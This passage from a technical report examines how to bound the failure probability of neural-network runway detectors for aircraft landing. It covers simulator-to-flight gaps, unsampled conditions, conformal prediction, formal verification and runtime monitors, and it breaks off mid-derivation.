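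Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. The campaign is more useful for finding kinds of failure than for estimating how often they occur. A simulator could have revealed the problem with the parallel runway if its scenery had included both runways. It could have revealed the losses in sharp turns only if the tester had run the detector as slowly as the onboard computer did. Between airports, the system also mistook a river with two bridges for a runway, which would have shown up in simulation only if someone had thought to simulate that part of the flight.

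Developers can add each of these to the simulator. But they then need new flights to check it, because a simulator adjusted to reproduce eighteen approaches will agree with those eighteen.

### The disagreement bound

One way to carry a simulated result over to real flight is to give every real approach a simulated twin with the same runway, track, light and weather. Let $d$ be the probability that the two disagree, meaning that the detector fails on one and passes the other. Whenever the real approach fails, either its twin fails too or the two disagree, so

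$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d$$

This bound holds however complicated the detector and simulator are, provided that the real approaches and their twins follow the operational model. It is slightly pessimistic because $d$ includes approaches that fail only in the simulator. If $d_+$ is the probability that only the real approach fails and $d_-$ the probability that only the simulated one does, then $p_{\text{real}} = p_{\text{sim}} + d_+ - d_-$. A tester could reduce $d_+$ by making the simulator deliberately harsh, with darker images or badly worn markings, but would still have to show that $d_+$ is small.

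Suppose that simulation has shown $p_{\text{sim}}$ to be below one in 100,000 and that the tester flies 50 real approaches, simulates their twins and finds no disagreement. The zero-failure formula gives the 95% upper bound on $d$:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

The real failure probability could therefore be as high as 5.8%, or 580 times the budget. A strict bound would be higher, because the bounds on $p_{\text{sim}}$ and $d$ could each be wrong. Allowing each a 2.5% chance of error raises the bound on $d$ to 7.1%.

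The simulations contribute nothing to this figure. The failure probability in the simulator is so low that all 50 twins almost certainly passed, and since there were no disagreements, all 50 real approaches passed too. Even without a simulator, those 50 successes would give an upper bound of 5.8% on the real failure probability.

To show that $d$ is below $10^{-4}$, the tester would need 29,956 paired flights without a disagreement, the same number as a direct test of the detector. That bound would use the whole budget and leave none for $p_{\text{sim}}$. If the tester split the budget equally between $d$ and $p_{\text{sim}}$, the test would need about 59,900 paired flights, twice as many as the direct test.

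### Learning more from each flight

When nearly every approach passes, testers learn more about a gap from a graded score than from counting passes and failures. Suppose the rule requires the system to lock on to the runway by 1 nautical mile, and the tester records the distance at which it does so. All the evening approaches to Sebastian meet this rule, but the shrinking lock-on distances show that the system is getting closer to failure.

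In a hypothetical test, the system locks on at an average of 1.9 nautical miles in the simulator and 1.75 in real flight, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. Fifty real flights measure their average to within about 0.03, which is precise enough to make the gap clear. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the system locks on too late on about 3 in a million simulated approaches and 0.9 in 10,000 real ones. The real figure is just within the budget, and estimating it this way takes 50 flights instead of 30,000.

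But the calculation depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, far beyond the values recorded on those flights. It is also sensitive to the standard deviation, which 50 flights give only to within about 10%. If the true standard deviation is 0.22 instead of 0.2, the failure probability is 3.3 in 10,000.

Errors of this size do occur. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* describes a network that predicts the standard deviation of its own corner errors. The predictions were good, but on LARD validation images they needed to be about 20% larger to match the actual errors. In the lock-on example, an underestimate of 20% would make the true failure probability ten times the calculated one, or about 9 in 10,000.

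A normal distribution also leaves out failures with a different cause. If the system locks on to a road instead of the runway on one approach in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that none of the 50 flights will include such an approach, in which case the measured distances would not reveal the problem.

Pairing makes comparisons of graded scores more precise. Much of the variation in lock-on distance comes from the runway and the light, which affect a real approach and its simulated twin alike. If the two distances have a correlation of 0.9 and equal standard deviations of 0.2, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.09. Ten paired flights then estimate the average gap as precisely as 50 unpaired ones. Pairing also helps when the test flights do not match the operational mix, because each real approach is compared with a simulation of the same conditions.

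For this to work, the twin has to reproduce the conditions that matter. A tester can copy the aircraft's track and the sun's position, but measuring the haze along the camera's line of sight is much harder. The track is also inexact. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed an uncertainty of 10 metres in the GPS positions they compared their system with.

### Correcting the simulated estimate

A tester can also use paired flights to correct the simulator's estimate instead of only bounding its error. With $N$ simulated approaches and $n$ paired flights, the corrected estimate is

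$$\hat{p}_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_{\text{sim}}(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f_{\text{real}}(x_i) - f_{\text{sim}}(x_i)\right]$$

where $f$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. This has the same form as Renganathan and Booth's correction for a surrogate, with the simulator in the surrogate's place. It is right on average even if the simulator is poor, as long as the paired flights are a random sample from the operational model.

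The precision of the corrected estimate depends on $d$, the rate at which simulated and real outcomes differ. When $N$ is very large, the estimate's variance is about $d/n$, compared with $p_{\text{real}}/n$ for real flights alone. The simulator therefore helps only if these differences are rarer than failures.

Suppose the real failure probability is one in 10,000, and the simulator reproduces 90% of these failures and adds as many false ones as it misses. Then $d$ is 2 in 100,000. Even with a simulator this good, the tester would need 200,000 paired flights, instead of a million unpaired ones, to reach a relative standard error of 10%.

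If the simulated and real results agree on all 50 flights, the correction and its apparent uncertainty are both zero, just as BSV's interval is zero when no test fails. The method is much better suited to common events, such as misses in single images. If the detector misses the runway in 4% of simulated images, and its miss rate on paired flights is 3 percentage points higher in real images than in simulated ones, the corrected miss rate is 7%. This is still a rate per image rather than per approach.

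Flying approaches where the simulator predicts failure is a good way to check whether those failures are real, and disagreements between simulation and flight should be easier to find there. But the dangerous disagreements are real failures on approaches where the simulator predicts success, which it does for nearly all approaches if the detector is good.

### Recording ordinary landings

Airliners fly many approaches, but few with the right camera on board. In *Vision-Based Aircraft Functions for Autonomous Flight Systems* (2025), Stoschek, who leads AI work at Airbus's innovation centre Acubed, gives the rate of Airbus take-offs and landings as one every 1.3 seconds. At that rate, Airbus aircraft make 30,000 landings in about 11 hours. If 100 airliners carried the camera and each landed four times a day, they would record 30,000 approaches in 75 days.

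Engineers could run the detector and tracker on recordings from these aircraft and count failures directly, without the detector guiding any of the flights. This avoids the simulation gap, but it assumes that the aircraft would have flown much the same path with the detector in control. If the detector were steering, a small error could change the aircraft's path and therefore its later views of the runway. The recordings don't include those views, so they can't show how the detector would have responded.

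The engineers would also need to know where the runway was in each image. They could calculate this from GPS, as Chigot and colleagues did, and review by eye every approach on which the detector appeared to fail. If faulty labels or clouds made the detector appear to fail on 1% of 30,000 approaches, they would have to separate about 300 false alarms from the roughly three real failures expected at the budgeted rate. That is manageable if they decide beforehand how much of a runway must be visible for a miss to count as a failure.

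## Conditions the samples did not represent

Recorded landings avoid the simulation gap, but they represent only the conditions in which they took place. If the 100 airliners in the last example collect their 30,000 approaches over 75 summer days and the detector fails on none, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is one in 10,000, but only for summer approaches. The recordings contain no snow-covered runways, so even missing every such runway would not lower a detector's chance of passing.

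Taking a larger sample from the same distribution does not show how the detector behaves in conditions that distribution leaves out. The zero-failure formula uses the probability that approaches drawn from the distribution all succeed, so the detector's behaviour in omitted conditions has no effect on the result. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint study by EASA and Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), therefore calls ensuring that inputs fit the right distribution "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data".

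### Splitting the failure probability

Let $u$ be the share of approaches in service that meet an unsampled condition. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the failure probability on the other approaches and $p_{\text{out}}$ the failure probability on these. Then

$$p_{\text{fail}} = (1-u)\,p_{\text{in}} + u\,p_{\text{out}}$$

The test bounds only $p_{\text{in}}$. If one approach in 1,000 meets an unsampled condition and the detector fails on a tenth of those approaches, the second term is $10^{-4}$. That uses up a failure budget of one in 10,000 even if the detector never fails under other conditions.

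This split depends on which conditions the tester sampled, even if the operational domain permits others. If the domain permits landings on wet runways but the simulator draws only dry ones, wet runways belong to the second term.

Kläs and colleagues include such a term in their safety argument for the stop-sign network described earlier. The network's intended scope is public streets in Germany, so it is out of scope if the car crosses into France or if Germany redesigns its signs. Since nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, they assume that the network always fails there:

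$$p_{\text{fail}} \le (1-u)\,p_{\text{in}} + u$$

In their example, the network may miss at most 0.2% of signs, and they put $u$ at 0.05%. Testing then has to show a miss rate below about 0.15%. For a runway detector with a budget of $10^{-4}$, the same rule gives:

| Share of approaches in unsampled conditions | Failure-free approaches needed in sampled conditions |
|---|---|
| None | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 33,300 |
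| 5 in 100,000 | about 59,900 |
| 9 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 10 in 100,000 | No number is enough |

The best evidence for a failure probability below 1 in these conditions would come from testing the detector in them, and they would then no longer be unsampled. This is a reason to assume that the detector always fails in unsampled conditions, though that may seem too harsh.

The developer also has to justify the value of $u$. Kläs and colleagues write that statistics alone usually cannot provide it. They suggest combining data on past use with expert estimates that are pessimistic enough for the required confidence level. For a runway detector, records of past flights can help estimate $u$, even if the aircraft carried no camera. If none of 59,900 randomly chosen past approaches met an unsampled condition, $u$ is below 5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. This works only for conditions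 that appear in the records, such as the airport or reported snow.

Experts have little experience of events this rare. A pilot who has made 10,000 approaches has a 61% chance of never having met a condition that affects one approach in 20,000.

Simple checks can reduce $u$. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the car is abroad, and that a GPS check would catch 99% of these. Similarly, an aircraft could switch off the detector at any airport not on an approved list.

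### How service can differ from the test

The mix of known conditions may change. If an airline moves many of its flights to the evening, the tester can reweight the existing results, as long as the test included enough evening approaches. Suppose a detector passes a zero-failure test of 29,956 approaches, about 300 of them (1%) at dusk. Those 300 show only that it fails on fewer than 1% of dusk approaches. If dusk flights then grow to 10% of the total, they could contribute a failure probability of $10^{-3}$, ten times the budget.

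Reweighting cannot help if the test left out a known condition, because there are no results to reweight. For example, the first LARD dataset covered only airports with a single runway, but according to *LARD 2.0*, airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. No weighting of the first dataset would show how a detector behaves when two parallel runways are in view. That situation left Daedalean's system without guidance on two approaches in Florida.

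Performance can change quickly just outside the tested range. The LARD 2.0 team trained one network to find only runways inside the operational domain, then tested it on runways slightly outside, where some angle or distance exceeded its limit but stayed within twice that limit. The network found 4,632 of these 8,178 runways, or 57%. A second network, trained to find runways both inside and slightly outside the domain, found 95%. The first network's training had discouraged it from reporting the outside runways, so the difference does not measure how well networks extrapolate in general. But testing the first network only inside the domain would not have shown that it misses 43% of the runways just outside.

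The samples may also miss a condition because it depends on a variable that nobody listed. A tester might vary the sun, the haze and the aircraft's position but not think of water on the runway, so every simulated runway is dry. In service, a wet runway can reflect a bright sky and hide the markings, even in good visibility. The developer cannot estimate how often this happens without realising that it matters.

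Recorded flights have an advantage here because a random sample of real approaches includes unlisted conditions about as often as they occur. If one approach in 1,000 is to a wet runway, a sample of 30,000 recorded approaches will include about 30. A detector that fails on a tenth of these will probably fail about three times, and the tester can then look for the cause.

Even a perfect sample can become outdated, because airports repaint markings, extend runways and put up buildings beside them. *LARD 2.0* reports that the corner positions in a public runway database are usually wrong by a few metres, and by more where maintenance or repainting has changed the markings. A landing system that relies on old coordinates will calculate the wrong position even when its detector finds the new corners perfectly. Under EASA's definition, which Torens and colleagues quote, data collected "at a different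 time" from the training data is likely to be out-of-distribution.

Kläs and colleagues therefore let $u$ grow with time. Suppose the share of an airline's approaches affected by changes at airports grows steadily from zero to 1% over a year. If the detector fails on a tenth of the affected approaches, these failures use up the budget in about five weeks, or in less than four days if it fails on all of them.

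A new camera changes every image. If its lens or sensor differs enough to matter, $u$ is 1 from the first flight, and the old test no longer supports any bound. The developer has to test again with the new camera or show that the difference does not affect the detector.

### Airports the detector has never seen

A new airport may have an unusual runway surface, unfamiliar surroundings or features that nobody thought to list. The tester can estimate how often such features cause trouble without identifying them, by treating each airport as one sample and counting the airports where the detector performs poorly.

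The LARD 2.0 team reserved about half of its 260 airports for testing, so none of the runways in the test images appear in the training images. Suppose that a tester tries a detector at 130 unseen airports and calls an airport bad if the detector fails on at least a tenth of approaches there. If none is bad, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound on the share of bad airports:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/130} \approx 0.023$$

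Up to 2.3% of airports could therefore still be bad. If the detector fails on a tenth of approaches at those airports, they contribute $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$ to the failure probability of an aircraft that flies only to new airports, which is 23 times the budget. Running more approaches at the same 130 airports would not lower the 2.3%. To bring the contribution down to $10^{-4}$, the tester would need to test 2,995 airports and find no bad ones. That is more than eleven times as many airports as LARD 2.0 contains.

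The tester also needs enough approaches at each airport to recognise a bad one. If the detector fails on a tenth of approaches at a bad airport, 29 approaches give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The tester would still miss one bad airport in twenty, which raises the bound from 2.3% to about 2.4%.

LARD 2.0's published scores cannot replace this test, because they are for single images and combine many airports. If the detector performed poorly at one airport among 130, the combined score would hardly change, because each airport supplies less than 1% of the images on average.

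The bound also assumes that the 130 airports are a random sample of those the aircraft will visit. LARD 2.0 covers only busy airports with good satellite imagery, and only runways with the usual rows of stripes at the threshold, which excludes some smaller runways. Xwing's airline flies Cessna Caravans, light aircraft that can use much smaller airports. Good results at large international airports might not carry over to these smaller ones.

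The test flights in Florida provide a little evidence about unfamiliar runways. Daedalean's system gave guidance on all 11 approaches to runways in its training data, but on only five of the seven approaches to other runways. With so few approaches, this difference could easily be due to chance. The parallel runway also caused both failures, and it might have caused failures at a familiar airport too.

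### Training on every runway served

Xwing avoided much of this problem by training on the runways where it planned to use the detector. Durand and colleagues call this "healthy" overfitting. Overfitting normally means that a network has learned its training examples too closely and does worse on others, but they argue it is acceptable here because the aircraft will keep returning to the same runways. The training data covered the airline's 65 airports and the alternates to which its aircraft might divert. These made up 80% of the development data, and the rest came from other airports to help the network generalise.

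This is a reasonable choice for an airline with a fixed network. The list of airports is short enough to test every one, so the tester does not have to infer from a sample how the detector will behave at the rest. Testing 29 approaches at each of the 65 airports would take 1,885 approaches, or less than five weeks of the airline's flights. This would have a good chance of revealing any airport where the detector fails on a tenth of approaches.

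But the nine flights in Xwing's certification set, at one landing each, could cover no more than nine of the 65 airports.

The choice reduces flexibility because the airline has to collect images of a new airport, retrain the neural network and test the new version before opening a route there. An aircraft in difficulty may also have to land somewhere that is neither on the route network nor on the list of alternates.

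Training on every runway also leaves less evidence that the detector recognises runways in general. Durand and colleagues kept images from the same landing out of both the training and certification sets, but images of the same runway could appear in both. A network could do well on such a test by recognising a hangar or a lake next to the runway, and might then fail if the airport demolished the hangar. Training on every runway reduces the risk from new places, but it may make the detector more sensitive to changes at familiar ones.

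A developer can combine the two approaches by training on every runway served and also testing at airports left out of training. Suppose that one approach in 1,000 is a diversion to an unfamiliar airport, and that a test at 130 unseen airports found no bad ones. Even if the detector failed on every approach to the 2.3% of airports that the test could not rule out as bad, those airports would add $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ to the failure probability per approach, less than a quarter of the budget. The test is therefore useful for an aircraft that rarely flies to new airports, although it is far too small for one that always does.

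### Measuring coverage

Developers often address unsampled conditions by measuring how thoroughly their data cover the operational domain. Durand and colleagues propose two indicators from FAA research, $R^2$ and $S^2$. The first measures how well a model fits its data, and the second is intended to show whether the training data cover the range in which the model will operate. They acknowledge that research on these indicators had so far covered only a single artificial neuron without an activation function, which is far simpler than a runway detector. They also propose a "distribution discriminator", which an earlier EASA and Daedalean study introduced to assess whether a dataset is complete.

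A coverage measure based on a list of variables can only find gaps in those variables. A dataset with images in all 15,625 of the earlier combinations of position and attitude has complete coverage by this measure, even if every image shows a dry runway. If the tester thinks to add a variable for wet and dry surfaces, the number of combinations doubles to 31,250, and the same dataset leaves half of them empty.

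Measures calculated from the images depend less on such a list. Torens and colleagues compare the brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of complexity) and edges of incoming images with those of the training images. A wet runway might change the brightness enough to be detected. But if an airport repaints the threshold stripes 100 metres farther along the runway, the corner positions change while all four values may stay almost the same.

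Coverage measures are still useful for finding known conditions that the test left out. High coverage just doesn't put a limit on $u$.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction enlarges each predicted box by a margin based on the detector's errors on calibration images. For each side of the box, the tester measures how far it would have to move outwards to include the whole runway, and chooses a margin large enough for nearly all of these images.

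Zouzou and colleagues set a separate margin for each of the four sides. To keep the total error rate below $\alpha$, they allow each side an error rate of $\alpha/4$. The enlarged box $\hat{b}^{\text{conf}}$ then satisfies

$$\Pr\left(b^{\text{true}} \subseteq \hat{b}^{\text{conf}}\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Zouzou and colleagues applied this to two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, using synthetic and real test images from LARD. By the usual measure, the detectors had average precisions of 97% and 98%, but their boxes rarely contained the entire runway. When the researchers counted a box as correct only if it did, the scores fell to about 1%. This matters because the next network may receive only the part of the image inside the box.

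They then enlarged the boxes with $\alpha = 0.3$, so at least 70% should contain the whole runway, and between 74% and 77% did. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the detector and how they calculated the margin. The stricter score rose to between 53% and 57%. The method fixed many boxes that were slightly too small.

With a single error score per example, conformal prediction can guarantee an error rate of $\alpha$ only if there are at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration examples. A tester who scored each approach by its largest box error would need at least 9,999 approaches to guarantee a rate of one in 10,000. That is about a third as many as the zero-failure test needs, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn, whereas the zero-failure test controls the risk that an unlucky sample passes a bad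 detector. With only 9,999 calibration approaches, the margin would also have to be as large as the largest error in any of them.

The guarantee is also an average over conditions. A tester could correctly guarantee that 95% of enlarged boxes contain the whole runway even if the box cut off part of it in every hazy image, as long as haze affects fewer than 5% of images. If the detector misses the runway completely, there is no box to enlarge, so the method addresses misplaced boxes more than missed runways, which the failure budget covers.

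Unsampled conditions are a problem mainly because the calibration and service data must be exchangeable. Images from one airport resemble each other more than they resemble images from another, so a large calibration set from a few airports does not justify the margin at a new one. A new camera or a repainted runway can also violate this requirement. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration data must match the conditions of use. They mention variants that tolerate some change, but a developer would need to know how large the change could be, which is impossible for a condition that nobody has identified.

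### Formal verification

Formal verification can prove that a network behaves correctly on every image in a defined set, including images that nobody has generated. The set usually contains all small changes to one starting image, such as every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The verifier calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each part of the network could produce for inputs in this set. If every possible final output is acceptable, the proof is complete. The calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones, so the first attempt may be inconclusive. Some verifiers then divide the problem into smaller parts until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

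In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues tested a Boeing network that locates 16 points on a runway, including its four corners. The network had 75 layers and about two million parameters, and took images of only 112 by 112 pixels. They chose 20 images at random and tried to prove that none of the 16 points would move by even one pixel. The verifier had up to three hours for each problem.

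Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, studied a much smaller network that draws a box around a runway. They used 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, taken in clear weather about 0.3 to 1.1 nautical miles from the runway. They set a looser requirement, that the box keep an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true one. The network always outputs one box, so the proofs cover where the box is but not whether the network finds a runway.

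Neither study covered camera movement. In 2023, Durand and colleagues judged formal verifiers too slow, and too limited to small networks, for real aerospace systems. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) have since extended verifiers to camera movement in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. They calculate how each pixel changes when a camera moves relative to a flat surface, then derive bounds on those changes for a verifier to use. They tried the method on a network that decides whether a runway is visible, which they had trained on LARD images without any special measures for robustness.

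| Network | Change to the image | Share of cases proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing key-point network | Brightness, up to 0.0005 | 18 of 20 |
| Boeing key-point network | Brightness, up to 0.05 | 16 of 20 |
| Boeing key-point network | Contrast, up to 5% | 18 of 20 |
| Boeing key-point network | Independent noise in each pixel, up to 0.00000001 | 20 of 20 |
| Boeing key-point network | Independent noise in each pixel, up to 0.001 | 0 of 20 |
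| Small box detector | Brightness, up to 0.004 | 94% |
| Small box detector | Brightness, up to 0.008 | 67% |
| Small box detector | Independent noise in each pixel, up to 0.0004 | 97% |
| Small box detector | Independent noise in each pixel, up to 0.0008 | 28% |
| Runway-visibility classifier | Camera shift, 10 cm | 16% |
| Runway-visibility classifier | Camera rotation, 1° | 1% |

If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), as is usual, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004. The Boeing network therefore tolerated brightness changes of about 13 steps on most images. The noise level at which all 20 proofs succeeded was about 400,000 times smaller than one step, too small to occur in such an image.

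An unproved case may still be safe. At the higher noise level, Kouvaros and colleagues found counterexamples for eight of the 20 images, and verification ran out of time on the other 12. Cohen and colleagues proved 97% of boxes safe at a noise level of 0.0004 with their best method, but only 25% for the same network with a cruder calculation of the overlap.

Many of the counterexamples that Kouvaros and colleagues found looked identical to the original image, yet at least one predicted key point had moved. Counterexamples can help a developer improve the network, but they do not show how often such errors occur in service, because the verifier searches for the worst combination of pixel changes, which real camera noise is very unlikely to produce.

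Kouvaros and colleagues also require each point to stay exactly where it was, which is stricter than a landing system needs. Small shifts in several corners may barely affect the calculated position or may add up to a serious error. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) addresses this by verifying key points jointly.

These proofs do not cover an airport, runway surface or type of weather that is missing from the starting images, unless the permitted changes include it. A uniform change in brightness does not reproduce rain on a runway, and small pixel changes do not turn an image of Reykjavík into one of another airport.

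Formal verification is better suited to filling the gaps between tests in known conditions. A surrogate such as BSV's relies on the assumption that images close to a passing one would also pass, and a verifier can check this. So far, though, proofs have covered only short distances. If the 999 simulated tests of Xwing's detector had been spread evenly over glide angle and distance, neighbouring tests would have been about 230 metres apart along the approach. Proofs that reached 10 cm either side of each test would cover less than a thousandth of that distance.

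## What the estimate can support in a safety argument

A developer who cannot show that a detector almost never fails can design the aircraft so that the detector's failures matter less. In the airliner that Thys and colleagues analysed, satellite navigation is the main source of guidance, so the cameras are allowed to fail to measure a visible runway on one approach in ten. A tester can support that limit without a simulator, using 29 independent real approaches with no failures. A limit of one in 10,000 would require 29,956 such approaches.

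A backup works best when the detector finds no runway, because the missing output is obvious and the aircraft can switch to the backup. When the detector puts the runway in the wrong place, nothing triggers the switch unless a runtime monitor, an in-flight check for inputs or outputs that should not be trusted, raises an alarm.

If a safety argument relies on a monitor, much of the evidence must be about the monitor rather than the detector. For a system that lands the aircraft by itself, Balduzzi and colleagues assigned runway detection to development level D, the level for minor failures, but assigned guidance and monitoring to level A, the strictest. They rated a complete loss of monitoring as catastrophic unless an independent system cross-checks the guidance.

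### Failures with a common cause

Suppose that a safety assessment allows wrong guidance without a warning on one approach in 10 million ($10^{-7}$). The detector badly misplaces the runway on one approach in 10,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these failures. The system then just meets its budget:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

The detector's failure probability has to include cases where it reports the runway in the wrong place. A test that counted only missed runways, like the one Moss and colleagues ran on Xwing's detector, does not estimate that probability.

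The monitor's figure has to hold for the failures that actually occur. Suppose that haze or glare causes 10% of the detector's failures and always defeats the monitor too. The probability of wrong guidance without a warning is then

$$10^{-4} \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.001) \approx 10^{-5}$$

This is about 100 times the budget, and it would barely fall even if the monitor caught every other failure. To meet the budget, the monitor must miss fewer than 0.1% of all detector failures.

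Excluding haze from the operational domain would help only if the crew or the aircraft could recognise it. The other failures already use 90% of the budget, so a check for haze would have to prevent 99.9% of the failures that haze causes.

Extra cameras can have the same weakness. The system that Paul and colleagues studied, which steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown, has one camera on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own neural network, and the flight computer signals a failure if the three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. Darkness, unlike dirt on one lens, affects all three results. The network they considered had a mean squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in three daytime conditions, although its training data included night images. If all three cameras feed copies of this network, the copies may make similar errors at night,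 and their results would then agree.

Shared data can also cause a joint failure. Daedalean's system estimated its position incorrectly when its database had the wrong runway width. A second camera and network using the same database would probably have produced the same error.

A comparison with satellite navigation avoids most of these common causes, because haze and darkness do not affect satellite signals. But the comparison is unavailable when those signals are jammed, and jamming is one of the main reasons to carry the camera.

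### How runtime monitors work

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidance identifies three things to monitor: the network's input, its output, and its internal representation of the scene. Researchers have tried monitoring all three on runway images.

**Unfamiliar images.** Out-of-distribution detection looks for images unlike those in the training data. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues used a monitor that scored each image crop for unfamiliarity and rejected crops above a threshold. They tested it on genuine runways and on objects that the detector had mistaken for runways during flights. At the chosen threshold, the monitor accepted 96.4% of the genuine runways, and 98.6% of the crops it accepted were genuine. (These figures take recall to be the share of genuine runways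 accepted. The report's text defines recall the other way round, but recall would then fall as the threshold rises, and in the results it rises.) The genuine runways the monitor rejected were very far away, very close or hard to see.

A looser threshold accepted 99.1% of the genuine runways, but only 87.6% of the accepted crops were genuine. These figures imply that it accepted about ten times as many false detections as the stricter threshold. They do not give the monitor's miss rate, because the share of accepted crops that are genuine depends on how many false detections the test set contained.

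**Inconsistent corners.** The geometric check described earlier measures how far the detected corners lie from where they should appear from the estimated pose. With the same symbols as before, and $\hat\beta$ for the estimated pose, the test statistic is approximately

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left\| \hat{y}_k - \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid \hat\beta) \right\|^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}}$$

If the network predicts its own uncertainty correctly, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because four corners provide two extra numbers. The probability that a good image exceeds a threshold $t$ is then $e^{-t/2}$, so a threshold of 13.8 gives an average of one false alarm per 1,000 good images.

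The false alarm rate is sensitive to errors in the predicted uncertainty. The network in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* needed a 20% correction to its predicted uncertainty. Without that correction, the same threshold would give about one false alarm per 120 images.

The study tested the check on only one kind of error. The network had once placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close, so the researchers shifted the predicted far corners by the same distance in every validation image. The shifted cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check catches large errors at one end of the runway, but it doesn't provide a miss rate for the mix of errors the network actually makes. The study notes that the check becomes less effective as the corner errors become more correlated.

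Valentin and colleagues monitored the internal activity of a network that locates runway corners. They broke this activity down into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to runway edges or threshold markings. They then used a simple classifier on 34 of these patterns to check whether the network had detected enough runway structure to support its output.

They tested it on image crops that contained a whole runway and on crops that contained none of its corners. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, so it would rank a random crop with a whole runway above a random crop with no corners 96% of the time. But a landing system must also detect when the predicted corners are slightly wrong. Valentin and colleagues write that errors of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, and their network's average error was 4.4 pixels. The experiment did not test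 whether the monitor could detect those errors.

### Three monitors on the same detector

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on the same runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not used in training. The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted cone. The image monitor compared brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with the training images. The feature monitor recorded the range of values computed near the network's output during correct detections, and rejected anything outside that range.

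The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was below 0.7. The last column below follows from the published results:

| Monitor | Errors caught, share of all images | Errors missed, share of all images | Correct results rejected, share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
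|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct results. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting images at random would not have changed the rate, so the domain and image monitors used alone were hardly better than chance.

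Some of the domain monitor's rejections were intentional, because the test set included images from outside the cone. The detector was also small and judged by a strict standard, and a better detector might make errors that are easier or harder to catch. Even so, the three monitors missed 52% of the errors, whereas the earlier example allows 0.1%.

Dario and colleagues then damaged the images in five ways. With slight random noise, the image monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected almost every image. A moderate blur like that of frosted glass raised the detector's error rate to 38.6%, and the image and feature monitors together missed 71% of those errors, which shows the danger of a common cause of failure.

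### Safety nets

In aviation research, a safety net is a table of the inputs on which a neural network is known to be wrong, together with the correct answers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built them for simplified versions of a collision-avoidance system. The full set of correct advice is too large for the memory of current aircraft computers, so a network stores a compressed version. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the advice and a small safety net corrected the rest, so the two together were right at every point on the grid of inputs.

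This works because the complete set of correct answers already exists, so a computer can compare the network with every entry. A runway detector has no such list, and there are too many possible images to check each one. Even at 112 by 112 pixels, there are more than $10^{30{,}000}$ possible grey images.

A developer can list the runways where the detector has failed and switch it off there. This protects against known problems, but not against failures at runways where nobody has seen one yet.

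### Testing the monitor on detector failures

Approaches on which the detector works correctly give almost no information about how often a monitor misses failures, so a tester has to estimate the miss rate from approaches on which the detector fails. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one failure in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 independent detector failures, all of which the monitor catches.

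If the detector fails on one approach in 10,000, it takes about 30 million random approaches to collect that many. Making the detector better and relying less on the monitor does not help:

| Detector failure probability | Permitted monitor miss rate | Detector failures needed | Random approaches needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 30 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | 1 in 100 | 299 | about 30 million |
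| $10^{-6}$ | 1 in 10 | 29 | about 29 million |

A zero-failure test of the whole system against a budget of $10^{-7}$ would also take about 30 million approaches. Splitting the budget between a detector and a monitor therefore reduces testing only if the tester can find detector failures faster than they occur in service.

The search methods described earlier can do this in a simulator, but they find some kinds of failure much more easily than others. If the tester draws approaches from a known proposal distribution, importance weights can correct for this. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the detector fails on approach $i$, let $v_i$ be 1 if the monitor raises no alarm, and let $w_i$ be the importance weight. The monitor's miss rate is then approximately

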